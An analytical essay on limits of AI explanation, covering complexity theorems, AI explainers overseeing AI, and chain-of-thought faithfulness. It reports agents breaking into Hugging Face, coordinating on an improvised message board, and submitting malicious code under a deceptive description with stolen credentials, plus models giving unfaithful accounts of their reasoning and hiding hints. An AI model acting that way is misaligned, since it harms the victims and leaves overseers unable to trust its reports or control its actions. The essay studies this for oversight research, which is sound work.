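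Rao considers smooth functions, whose output can change only by a limited amount when the input changes slightly. Such a function can be described approximately by dividing the possible inputs into small cells and giving one output for each. With ten steps per input variable, two variables make 100 cells and ten make ten billion. But the number of cells needed depends on how varied the actual inputs are. Rao imagines data with 1,000 measurements per case that lie close to a surface with only ten dimensions, so the exponent in the number of cells is 10 instead of 1,000.

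These figures are also upper limits. Rao claims a matching lower limit for every smooth function, but it can hold only for the more irregular ones, because a function that always gives the same output is also smooth. He did not measure any trained models, so he did not establish how simple they are.

### The complexity gap

Rao's main theorem applies to every model, random or not. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because one line of code prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

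Rao treats the target model *f* and its explanation *g* as functions from inputs to outputs, and writes K(*f*) and K(*g*) for their Kolmogorov complexities. His *complexity gap theorem* is that if K(*g*) is smaller than K(*f*) by more than a certain constant, *f* and *g* give different outputs for at least one input.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. If *g* gave the same output as *f* for every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. Then *f* would have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is impossible. The constant isn't necessary if we measure the complexity of both functions in the same programming language.

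A result that follows so easily can't establish much about how good a short explanation can be. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a steady income, except for applicants with one odd combination of answers to the ten questions. An explanation that omits the exception is simpler than the rule and wrong in one case out of 1,024. The theorem guarantees an error somewhere, but not that the error is common or affects anyone. The theorem is also hard to apply to a particular model, because no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. A developer can find upper limits, such as the size of the weights, but usually can't show that no shorter description exists.

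Rao also compares local explanations, which cover only the inputs close to a particular applicant, with global ones, which cover every input. A global explanation can also serve as a local one, so the best local explanation of a given length is at least as accurate near the applicant as the best global one. He then tries to show how much shorter local explanations can be. If a smooth model's score changes by at most two points per unit of change in the inputs, and we tolerate an error of 0.1 points, then stating the applicant's own score is enough for all inputs within 0.05 units of the applicant.

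For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the area into small cells and assumes that a short program can return the right score for each cell. But the program may need a lot of space to store those scores. His proof therefore holds only for small neighbourhoods, where the explanation is essentially "the score hardly changes near you". This is short and accurate, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision.

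### Rao's trilemma for regulators

Rao concludes from the complexity gap that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error all at once. If developers are allowed to build models of any complexity, some models will be too complex for a person to understand. Any explanation simple enough for a person to understand will then differ from such a model on at least one input.

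Whether this error is "negligible" depends on how we measure it. Rao uses the *worst-case error*, the largest difference between model and explanation on any input. For a yes/no decision, this measure counts one wrong case in a trillion as much as being wrong every time. If we use the average error instead, an explanation that is wrong once in a trillion cases is nearly perfect. Rao writes that the error becomes non-negligible as models get more complex, but the minimum error in his theorem is the smallest possible difference between two different outputs, which doesn't grow with complexity.

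Models also don't have to be complex just because their capability is unrestricted, and a very capable one might have a fairly simple description. The trilemma does rule out a law that requires every model anyone might build to have a perfect explanation short enough for people to understand. Rao suspects a similar conflict in the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have "sufficient transparency" and remain accurate. But "sufficient" leaves room for some error, so the Act doesn't obviously require anything impossible.

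His practical advice is sensible even if the theorem is weaker than it looks. Regulators can restrict how complex models may be, accept some error in explanations, or give up on explanations that people can follow. He suggests they state how much error they will allow, with a lower limit where the risks are higher.

### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

Suzuki and Wang also consider how well the model performs. They argue that four things can't all be true at once: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They assume that an interpretable explanation must at least be short, without trying to define "interpretable". So if no short explanation exists, no interpretable one does either.

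They measure performance by *log-perplexity*, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct output. If the model gives it a probability of 1/8, the log-perplexity is 3 bits, because 1/8 is 2⁻³. An explanation is *completely faithful* in their sense if a fixed computer program can use it to work out the exact probability of every output. The *conditional complexity* of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it when the input is already available. Their inequality is

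E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[L × |eₓ|] + E[2 log(L × |eₓ| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c.

Here X is the input, Y is the correct output, and Q(Y | X) is the probability the model gives Y. The explanation eₓ has |eₓ| characters, each taking at most L bits. C is the conditional complexity, E is the average over all cases, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The logarithm of the explanation's length is small compared with the length itself. Apart from small terms, the average log-perplexity plus the average length of a completely faithful explanation must be at least the average complexity of the correct output.

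The proof uses the explanation as part of a description of the output, Y. A computer that has the explanation can work out the probability the model gives to each possible output. A standard code then gives likely outputs short labels, so that the label for Y is about −log Q(Y | X) bits long. The explanation and the label together are enough to reproduce Y, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program for Y.

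Suppose the correct answer to a question has a conditional complexity of 10,000 bits, and the model's log-perplexity for it is 2,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation must then be at least about 8,000 bits long. At seven bits per character, that is about 1,140 characters, or 200 words, which most people can read in a minute.

#### Short and long outputs

The inequality hardly matters for a loan decision. A tiny program can print either of the two possible outputs, so the conditional complexity can't exceed a small constant. If a model always refuses a particular applicant, then in Suzuki and Wang's sense "the probability of refusal is 1" is a completely faithful explanation, even though it gives no reason for the refusal. The bank's rule for all applicants may still be too complex to state briefly, but that follows from the counting argument or Rao's theorem, not from this inequality.

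The inequality matters more for long generated outputs such as images, reports and computer programs. Even for these, the conditional complexity is never much greater than the length of the output, because a program can always contain the output and print it. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output. It requires at most about a page of explanation for a one-page answer, although it could require a book for a detailed image.

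Whether a long output requires a long explanation also depends on why the output is complex. Suppose a user asks for 1,000 random coin tosses. The result has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the best model gives every sequence the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so its log-perplexity is also 1,000 bits. The explanation therefore doesn't need to include any of the sequence, and "all sequences are equally likely" is completely faithful. If the correct answer is always the same patternless string of 1,000 bits, a perfect model has a log-perplexity of zero, and its explanation must contain the whole string. Suzuki and Wang use an example of the second kind to show that their inequality can require long explanations.

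Real text lies in between. Some of its detail is arbitrary, because a good answer could have used other words, and some is fixed, such as names and dates. Suzuki and Wang can't calculate how complex real environments are, and they acknowledge that this part of their argument is a hypothesis. They support it by observing that nobody could generate good text before large language models existed. That is suggestive, but a good short model could exist and still be hard to find.

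They also point out that the theorem can cover a model's internal workings if we count the activations as part of the output. Even a loan decision then has a very long output, and a completely faithful explanation may have to be long too. But such an explanation would have to let a computer reconstruct every activation, which is much more than an applicant or a regulator needs.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that designers of AI governance should assume that explanations will never be completely faithful. That seems a safe assumption for systems that write reports or draw pictures. But their inequality gives no reason to accept an unfaithful explanation of a single decision by a system that only answers yes or no.

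### When the explainer knows too much

A short, faithful explanation is of little use if the explainer can't find a way to get it across to the reader. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models this difficulty separately from length. It represents each person's knowledge as a network of concepts, with links between those that fit together. To explain a new concept, the explainer must find a concept the reader already knows and a path from it to the new one. For instance, a doctor who doesn't know how a random forest works may quickly understand it as a way of getting many second opinions.

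Their assumptions are generous. Both sides are rational and honest, want the explanation to succeed and communicate perfectly. They have some knowledge in common, and the reader accepts any path, however long. Their only problem is that neither can see the other's network, so the explainer has to try one concept after another until the reader recognises one. In the simplest version, every concept in the explainer's network is linked to every other. If the explainer knows N concepts, including the one to explain, and the reader shares K of them, the expected number of attempts is

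N / (K + 1).

An explainer who knows 100 concepts and shares nine with the reader will need ten attempts on average, while one who knows 1,000 and shares the same nine will need 100. More knowledgeable explainers can therefore find explaining harder. But this result depends on the shared knowledge staying the same. If the second explainer shares 99 concepts with the reader, the average falls back to ten.

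Each failed attempt is also evidence that the explainer and the reader share few concepts. Suppose the first explainer thinks it equally likely that the reader shares nine of the other 99 concepts or none at all. The first attempt has a 4.5% chance of success. After ten failures, the chance that the reader shares nine concepts has fallen from 50% to 27%, and the next attempt has only a 2.7% chance of success. If success is worth the effort of 30 attempts, it was rational to start but is no longer rational to continue, even though the two may still share a concept that the explainer hasn't tried. Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust an AI system because nobody has managed to explain its output to them in time.

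The weakest assumption is that the explainer searches blindly. Kim and colleagues' proposed conversational model, for instance, would start from what the user already knows. A language model trained on what people have written may also predict fairly well which concepts a doctor or a loan applicant will recognise. But the assumption that readers accept a path of any length is too optimistic, because working memory holds so little. Truong and colleagues warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, so a reader may stop asking questions without having understood anything.

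### Is a short description an easy one?

The results on compression measure explanations in bits, which are a poor measure of how hard something is for a person to understand. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, whom Yampolskiy quotes, make this objection to Kolmogorov complexity, arguing that it measures how much information something contains rather than how hard it is to understand.

To show how little people can memorise, Suzuki and Wang cite the world record of 70,000 digits for reciting pi. But a short program can compute all of those digits, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. A short program may also need billions of steps to run, and if a reader with the whole program in front of them still cannot predict its output, the human limit is tighter than the mathematics suggests.

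Explanations that are long but easy would be a more serious challenge to the impossibility results. Suzuki and Wang reply that if a long text is easy because it is regular, a short program can use the same regularity, so a short version must exist. This works for "01" repeated a million times, but some long texts are easy because of what the reader already knows. An expert who recognizes larger chunks in effect reads a different language. Changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which hardly matters for a model with billions of weights. But an explanation for a loan applicant may be only a few hundred bits long, and a familiar word could save much of that. Even so, no expert's language can have short descriptions for most of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, because the counting argument applies to every language.

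People can also understand a long text without being able to reproduce it. A novel of 100,000 words takes up about four million bits, and its readers can explain why the heroine left her husband even after forgetting most of the sentences.

### What a partial explanation can get right

The compression results limit explanations that reproduce everything a system does, or at least the exact probability of every output. Most readers need much less. Rao proposes that a regulator set separate requirements for each purpose, specifying which inputs matter, how much error is acceptable, what kind of explanation is sufficient and how complex it may be. For a loan applicant, the relevant inputs might be today's application and the same application after another year in the job. The model's two answers take up two bits, however complex the model is, and an explanation can get both exactly right.

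A partial explanation can be true for every input. For example, the short statement "The decision never depends on place of birth" can be exactly true of a model that nobody could describe in full. A regulator looking for discrimination may need to know little else.

Checking such a sentence can be much harder than stating it. If place of birth is one of ten yes/no inputs, the regulator can compare the 512 pairs of applications that differ only in that answer. With 100 inputs there are 2⁹⁹ pairs, too many for any computer to test, so the regulator would have to examine how the model works or make sure that the model never receives the information, either directly or through other inputs that reveal it. Somebody also has to work out which of the many true sentences about a model a particular reader needs, which requires knowing both the model and the reader.

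## Why use AI to explain AI, and is that circular?

A bank employee who knows both the model and the applicant could choose the right sentence to explain one refused loan, but that becomes impossible when the material would take years to read. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.

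One person spending a minute on each would need about 1,170 hours to read them, or almost seven months of full-time work. The investigators, who had six days on OpenAI's premises, also had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). If they averaged just one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 238 words per minute would need 34 working years to read them all.

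### How the investigators read the messages

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. Copies of the model, often directing further copies, searched the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. For each relevant entry, the model explained what was happening and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another copy then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, but only parts of the transcripts, usually those the model had picked out.

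Here the model selected entries from the transcripts and judged which of them deserved a person's attention. It also had to translate them, because the agents wrote in strings of abbreviations that were hard to understand out of context.

The model made mistakes in all three tasks. When it prepared the data for one chart, it left out a large part, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. When it summarized a case in which an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, it didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When it judged what mattered, it produced reports that ran to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators didn't have time to read much of what some of the searches produced, and could have used another way to filter the model's output.

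METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But nobody had that much time, and the investigators acknowledge that they had to defer substantially to the model.

### The circularity argument

This kind of reliance invites an objection, which we can set out in five steps:

1. A full explanation of what a large AI system did is more than a reader can take in.
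2. So someone or something has to select what the reader sees.
3. At this scale, only another AI system can do that.
4. That AI system is opaque too.
5. So the reader has exchanged one opaque system for another.

The idea that only AI can oversee AI dates back to at least 2016, when the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, proposed "AI Guardians", AI systems that oversee other AI systems. They argued in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* that no human can monitor systems that keep learning after launch, let alone in real time. One guardian would investigate why a company's drones kept crashing. Another would make sure a self-driving car didn't learn to speed from human drivers.

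The Etzionis also asked who would guard the guardians. They answered that people should have the final say and that every system should have an off switch. But people also need to know when to use the switch, and if no human can monitor the car's software, they have to rely on the guardian for that.

In a 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in cycles that can outpace human understanding. Without work to make AI understandable, they added, people could end up relying on systems they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). They also expect communication between AI agents to drift away from human language, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that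 humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. The abbreviations on the agents' message board suggest that this drift has begun.

Horvitz and West don't think people need to understand every parameter, and they consider even partial understanding useful if it reveals risks early. One of their remedies is that AI systems contributing to their own development should also produce explanations for people to examine. But those explanations would come from the same systems that people have trouble understanding, so the remedy needs an answer to the circularity argument.

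### Regress, circle or dependence?

Using an opaque AI system as an explainer can lead to a regress, a circle or dependence. In a *regress*, each explainer needs another to explain it, without end. In a *circle*, a model explains itself. In *dependence*, the reader relies on an explainer they can't follow, with no further explainer behind it.

Most people already depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* points out that human minds, too, are often opaque to each other. A patient who can't follow a radiologist's reasoning can still ask about the radiologist's training and record, or get a second opinion. People who disagree about facts can turn to courts and science, which Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) describes as relatively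 slow and costly institutions with authority over what is true. Depending on an AI explainer is acceptable if comparable checks work for it.

It is more worrying when a model explains itself, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) stresses that a language model's explanation of its own answer is just another run of the model. The Hugging Face investigation was partly circular in this way, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the transcripts. The investigators didn't notice the model lying, but they can't rule it out and aren't confident they would have caught it.

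*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) raises the problem of regress: if a larger system explains a language model, who explains the larger system? The regress is infinite only if every explainer must be explained before anyone may rely on it. We don't require that of other sources of information. Someone who has never heard of thermal expansion can check a thermometer in ice water and boiling water, and then rely on it. The explainer also doesn't have to be larger than the target model, because it only has to find what one reader needs, not reproduce everything the target model does.

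Cheng rejects self-explanation for a different reason. He takes Gödel's incompleteness theorem to mean that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself from within. But the theorem is about what a system can prove. If a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, then some statements about numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from it. This doesn't prevent a system from describing itself. Gödel's own proof works by describing the system's proofs inside the system, and programmers have written short programs that print their own complete code. Researchers have to test whether a language model's account of itself is true, since a theorem about arithmetic can't settle that.

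He also argues that people and language models can't solve the problem together, because neither can fully explain itself. But a person who wants to understand a language model doesn't have to explain their own brain first.

### Is a full explanation an expert system?

Cheng's main argument is that the valuable part of a language model can't be explained at all. If so, it hardly matters whether a human or an AI does the explaining. The argument relies on a comparison with *expert systems*, the programs that dominated AI in the 1980s. Engineers built them by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into if-then rules.

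He argues that if someone could fully explain a language model, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so no set of readable rules can capture everything a language model does. He concludes that a language model's valuable capabilities are exactly the ones such rules can't fully capture.

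Cheng's argument uses "expert system" in two senses. He equates a full explanation with an expert system, meaning any set of readable rules, but then cites the failure of the particular expert systems that people built. Their failure shows that engineers couldn't get good enough rules by interviewing specialists. It doesn't show that no such rules exist, and researchers might still extract better ones from a trained network.

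Cheng has another reason to think that they don't. In an ancient Chinese story, Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pushed, and so on. Cheng holds that if-then rules can't capture variables that continuously influence one another like this, and that a language model's parameters influence one another in the same way. But computers store a model's weights with a limited number of digits and process them in separate steps, so the program that runs the model, together with its weights, is a list of simple instructions that reproduces the model exactly. The obstacle is that the list is too long for anyone to read in a reasonable time, which brings us back to the limits on short explanations.

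Even if no readable set of rules covered everything a model does, a short one could still cover a particular risk or valuable capability. Cheng says his argument doesn't deny the value of interpretability research, which can narrow "the most dangerous blind spots" and build local understanding.

### Selecting by a fixed rule

The circularity argument is right that a full explanation is too long and that something has to select from it, but the selecting doesn't have to be done by AI. The message board was part of a store of about 20 million entries. The agents began their messages with "zz", apparently to put them at the top of a list in reverse alphabetical order, so the investigators kept only the entries that began that way, which reduced the store to 1.2 million. Most of those were fragments of files, and once reassembled they came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

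Anyone can understand this rule and see that it leaves out every entry that starts with something else. The investigators examined those entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like intentional communication.

A clear rule for selecting transcripts can still miss most of the relevant activity. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A broader rule, selecting every transcript from that week that mentioned the message board, raised the figure to over 90%.

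Rules like these also only match patterns in the text. When the investigators used them to sort messages by type, almost 82,000 entries fitted none of the categories. No keyword search can reliably show whether an agent was trying to deceive someone.

AI agents wrote many of the sorting rules, and METR is not fully confident that all of them work as intended. But a person can read these rules and test them on examples, so AI can help with selection without making it opaque. AI has no comparable alternative yet for translating and judging thousands of transcripts.

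### Using a simpler explainer

An explainer also doesn't have to be as opaque as the target model. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis compare a guardian to a circuit breaker, which is much simpler than the electrical system it protects but quite reliable. Since opacity depends on what a person needs to know, a homeowner can understand a circuit breaker well enough without understanding every appliance in the house.

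The comparison works for some risks. A circuit breaker can be simple because the danger shows up in one measurable quantity, the current. A speed limiter in a self-driving car can be simple for the same reason. But no single measurement reveals that an agent has given malicious code a misleading description. An explainer has to understand both the code and what people would normally take the description to mean, which simple systems can't do.

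A simpler explainer may also make the same mistakes as a complicated one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge for grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one cheaper judge, even when they had more room to reason. The paper doesn't establish why, but the judges may have learned from similar data or read the criteria too literally, and in some cases the human graders disagreed. It also tested only two of the cheaper judges, so others may share fewer errors with language models.

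### Asking several explainers

If one explainer might be wrong, the reader could ask several and see whether they agree. This helps less if the explainers tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

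Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students who had never met would also pick the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. But Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since good models will agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong. If they don't explain all of it, choosing the best available models as explainers will make the explainers less independent.

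Using an AI judge from a different provider may not make the check much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. If eight out of ten judges agree but several of the eight share a blind spot, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

We can estimate how much an additional opinion is worth. Suppose that *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with no tendency to guess too high or too low, and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

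*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)

independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By this formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1.3. Some correlation is inevitable, because a surprising event makes everybody wrong in the same direction. But the paper puts the usual figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3. With a correlation of 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent forecasters.

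These numbers are for forecasting, and they probably won't be exactly the same for explaining. But the Hugging Face investigation includes one discouraging case. After GPT-5.6 Sol played down the malicious code, the investigators asked another copy to review the incident. The second copy replied that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

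A second review can still find problems that the first one missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the problems found in two reviews by the same model overlapped by only 52%. This figure leaves out any problems that both reviews missed, so disagreement is more useful than agreement. If two explainers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a person knows where to look.

### Checking an explainer like an instrument

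People can check an opaque explainer without understanding how it works, by comparing its results with answers they already have. For example, the transcripts didn't record when each action took place. With a lot of help from GPT-5.6 Sol, the investigators built a method that looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid known times from it one at a time and compared its estimates with them. In about 139,000 such tests, half the errors were below roughly 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the correct times of 20 actions, which confirmed that the method worked well.

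The results of such a test apply only to conditions like those it was run in. The known times tended to be close together, so the tests provide little evidence about long stretches without a known time. The worst estimate was about nine hours off.

The investigators used a similar check to see how much was missing from the first 285 transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and had the model search for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. The model found the author of only three of those 15, and OpenAI later found six. With the larger set of transcripts, the model traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action and another six to a likely author. An AI did the searching, but a person can look up each match in the transcript.

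### A thousand decisions

Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. An explainer flags the decisions that look doubtful, and a bank employee reviews only those. The table compares an explainer whose blind spots differ from the model's with one that shares them.

| | Different blind spots | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Right decisions flagged | 95 | 95 |
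| Decisions the employee reviews | 135 | 105 |
| Wrong decisions that pass | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions expected among 100 random unflagged ones | 1.2 | 4.5 |

With shared blind spots, four times as many errors pass, but the employee's queue only shrinks from 135 to 105, which the employee could easily mistake for normal variation. The employee also finds 10 errors instead of 40, so the bank's model seems better than it is. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this effect when they used one language model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

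The employee can usually tell the two explainers apart by checking a random sample of 100 unflagged decisions, which should contain about one error in the first case and four or five in the second. If the bank investigates the explainer whenever the sample contains three or more errors, it will catch the one with shared blind spots about 85% of the time and raise a false alarm about the better one 10% of the time. In either case, the employee reviews fewer than 240 decisions instead of 1,000.

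This only works if the employee judges the sample without the explainer's help. An employee who reads the explainer's summary of each decision instead of the application itself may miss the same 40 errors. The explainer shouldn't choose the sample either. In one check, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on a random sample that GPT-5.6 Sol had selected, which weakens the check if the model might be deceptive.

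Random checks are also poor at finding rare events. If three of 1,300 transcripts contain a serious deception, a random sample of 100 will miss all three 79% of the time. Three mistakes hardly matter to a bank that wants to know its error rate, but they could matter more than everything else to someone investigating a dangerous AI system.

### When the circle does harm

How much harm the circularity does depends on the kind of claim the AI makes. If it reports that something is present, it can cite the location, and a reader can check. One of the twelve searches in the Hugging Face investigation looked for agents that had considered alerting a human. The model reported ten examples, and the investigators counted between three and six of them as real. The false ones did little damage because a person could read the passages and discard them. This check works even though GPT-5.6 Sol is opaque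 and copies of it took part in the attack.

The same search also supports the claim that agents hardly ever considered alerting anyone. Readers can't check this claim by looking up a passage, so they have to trust that the model didn't overlook or conceal other examples. METR warns that its own search for deception can't rule out much clearer cases, especially if there were only a few. If the explainer tends to excuse the same behaviour as the agents it is reading about, the circularity does real harm, and using more copies of the same explainer won't fix it.

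A bank's explainer can show an applicant the missed payments that counted against them, and the applicant can compare these with their own records. If the explainer generates a statement for a regulator that nothing in the model depends on place of birth, the regulator should ask for evidence that doesn't come from the explainer. This could be a random sample of decisions that people review, test cases with known answers, or a proof that a simple program can check.

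## Can a model give a true account of its own decisions?

When the target model is a language model, the bank can skip the separate explainer and ask the model why it refused a loan. A model that explains itself may repeat its own mistakes, but it may also have information about its workings that no outside explainer has.

A model can explain its decisions in two ways. A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers. A model can also give an account afterwards, when somebody asks for one. Language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. A chain of thought can therefore help to produce the answer, much as written working helps a person with long multiplication, but a later account cannot.

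Training doesn't automatically make either kind faithful. A language model first learns to continue human-written text, so it learns what explanations usually look like. Developers then train *reasoning models*, which write long chains of thought, largely by rewarding correct final answers. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reward favours relevant, well-supported reasoning but does little to keep it short or make the model disclose a conclusion it reached early. If the answer is right, a chain of thought that omits the real reason can earn the same reward as one that includes it.

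### Sarkar's argument

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research argues that a genuine explanation of an output draws on facts about how the model produced it, such as its weights, activations or training data. A model has to run again to explain an answer, and the explanation can't reflect what happened in the first run if the model has no access to it. Asking for the answer and explanation together may improve the answer, but Sarkar thinks it doesn't connect the explanation to how the model produced that answer. He calls such texts *exoplanations* because they come from outside the process they are meant to describe.

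He illustrates the harm with two New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

When a language model explains an answer, it has access to some information about how it reached that answer. Its attention layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so it can draw on activations from the part of the text where it worked out the answer. Experiments are needed to show whether the model uses this information.

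### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In one well-known case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, did not give a true account of how it added 36 and 59. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built an approximate replica of the network from units easier to interpret than neurons, and followed the connections between those units.

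The model added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One was approximate, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and the model had in effect memorised that their sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also traced the computation for this version of the question. It used the same units as before, and nothing in the two calculations corresponds to carrying a 1.

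Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through repeated adjustment of its weights, and neither process required its explanations to match its method.

Claude's account is still a valid proof that the answer is 95, so anyone who only wants to check the sum can use it. But it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know where the model might go wrong with other numbers, because they would look for forgotten carries instead of poor estimates.

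The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the replica doesn't match the original model perfectly. They therefore tested their findings by changing activations in Claude itself. The unit for "6 plus 9" is also active when Claude completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which requires adding 1959 and 36 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the unit for "9 plus 9", the year changed to 1998, as expected if the unit supplies the last digit.

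Other models don't seem to use the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a spiral. They propose that the models add by rotating these points, rather like moving the hands of a clock.

### The hint test

Claude wrote no reasoning before it answered 95, so the addition example doesn't tell us whether chains of thought are faithful. Tracing a long chain of thought in the same detail would take a lot of work, so researchers can instead plant a reason in the question and see whether the model mentions it.

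Suppose a bank's language model approves an application. The staff then resubmit it with one extra sentence: "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one." If the model now refuses and its reasoning mentions only the applicant's short time in the job, that reasoning omits the sentence that changed the decision.

The test goes back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the answers in the worked examples in a pattern. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these biases shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned the biases in their chains of thought.

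In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to two reasoning models, using six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought included the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their chains of thought disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

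Young used the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He gave each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each hint in turn, which always pointed to a wrong answer. He counted a model as influenced only if it switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the question. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. For a second measure, Young searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and had a panel of three other models judge the chains of thought that contained none.

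| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
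| Somebody obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7% by the first measure and 82.6% by the second. Rates by the first measure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly mattered.

The two measures probably differ in the professor's row because they count different things. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds passes the word search, but Claude Sonnet 4 may not classify it as presenting the professor's opinion as a reason. Whether such a chain of thought is faithful depends on how much we require it to disclose.

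The results also depend on how researchers write the hints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the two tests, and that the judges applied different criteria. We therefore can't treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

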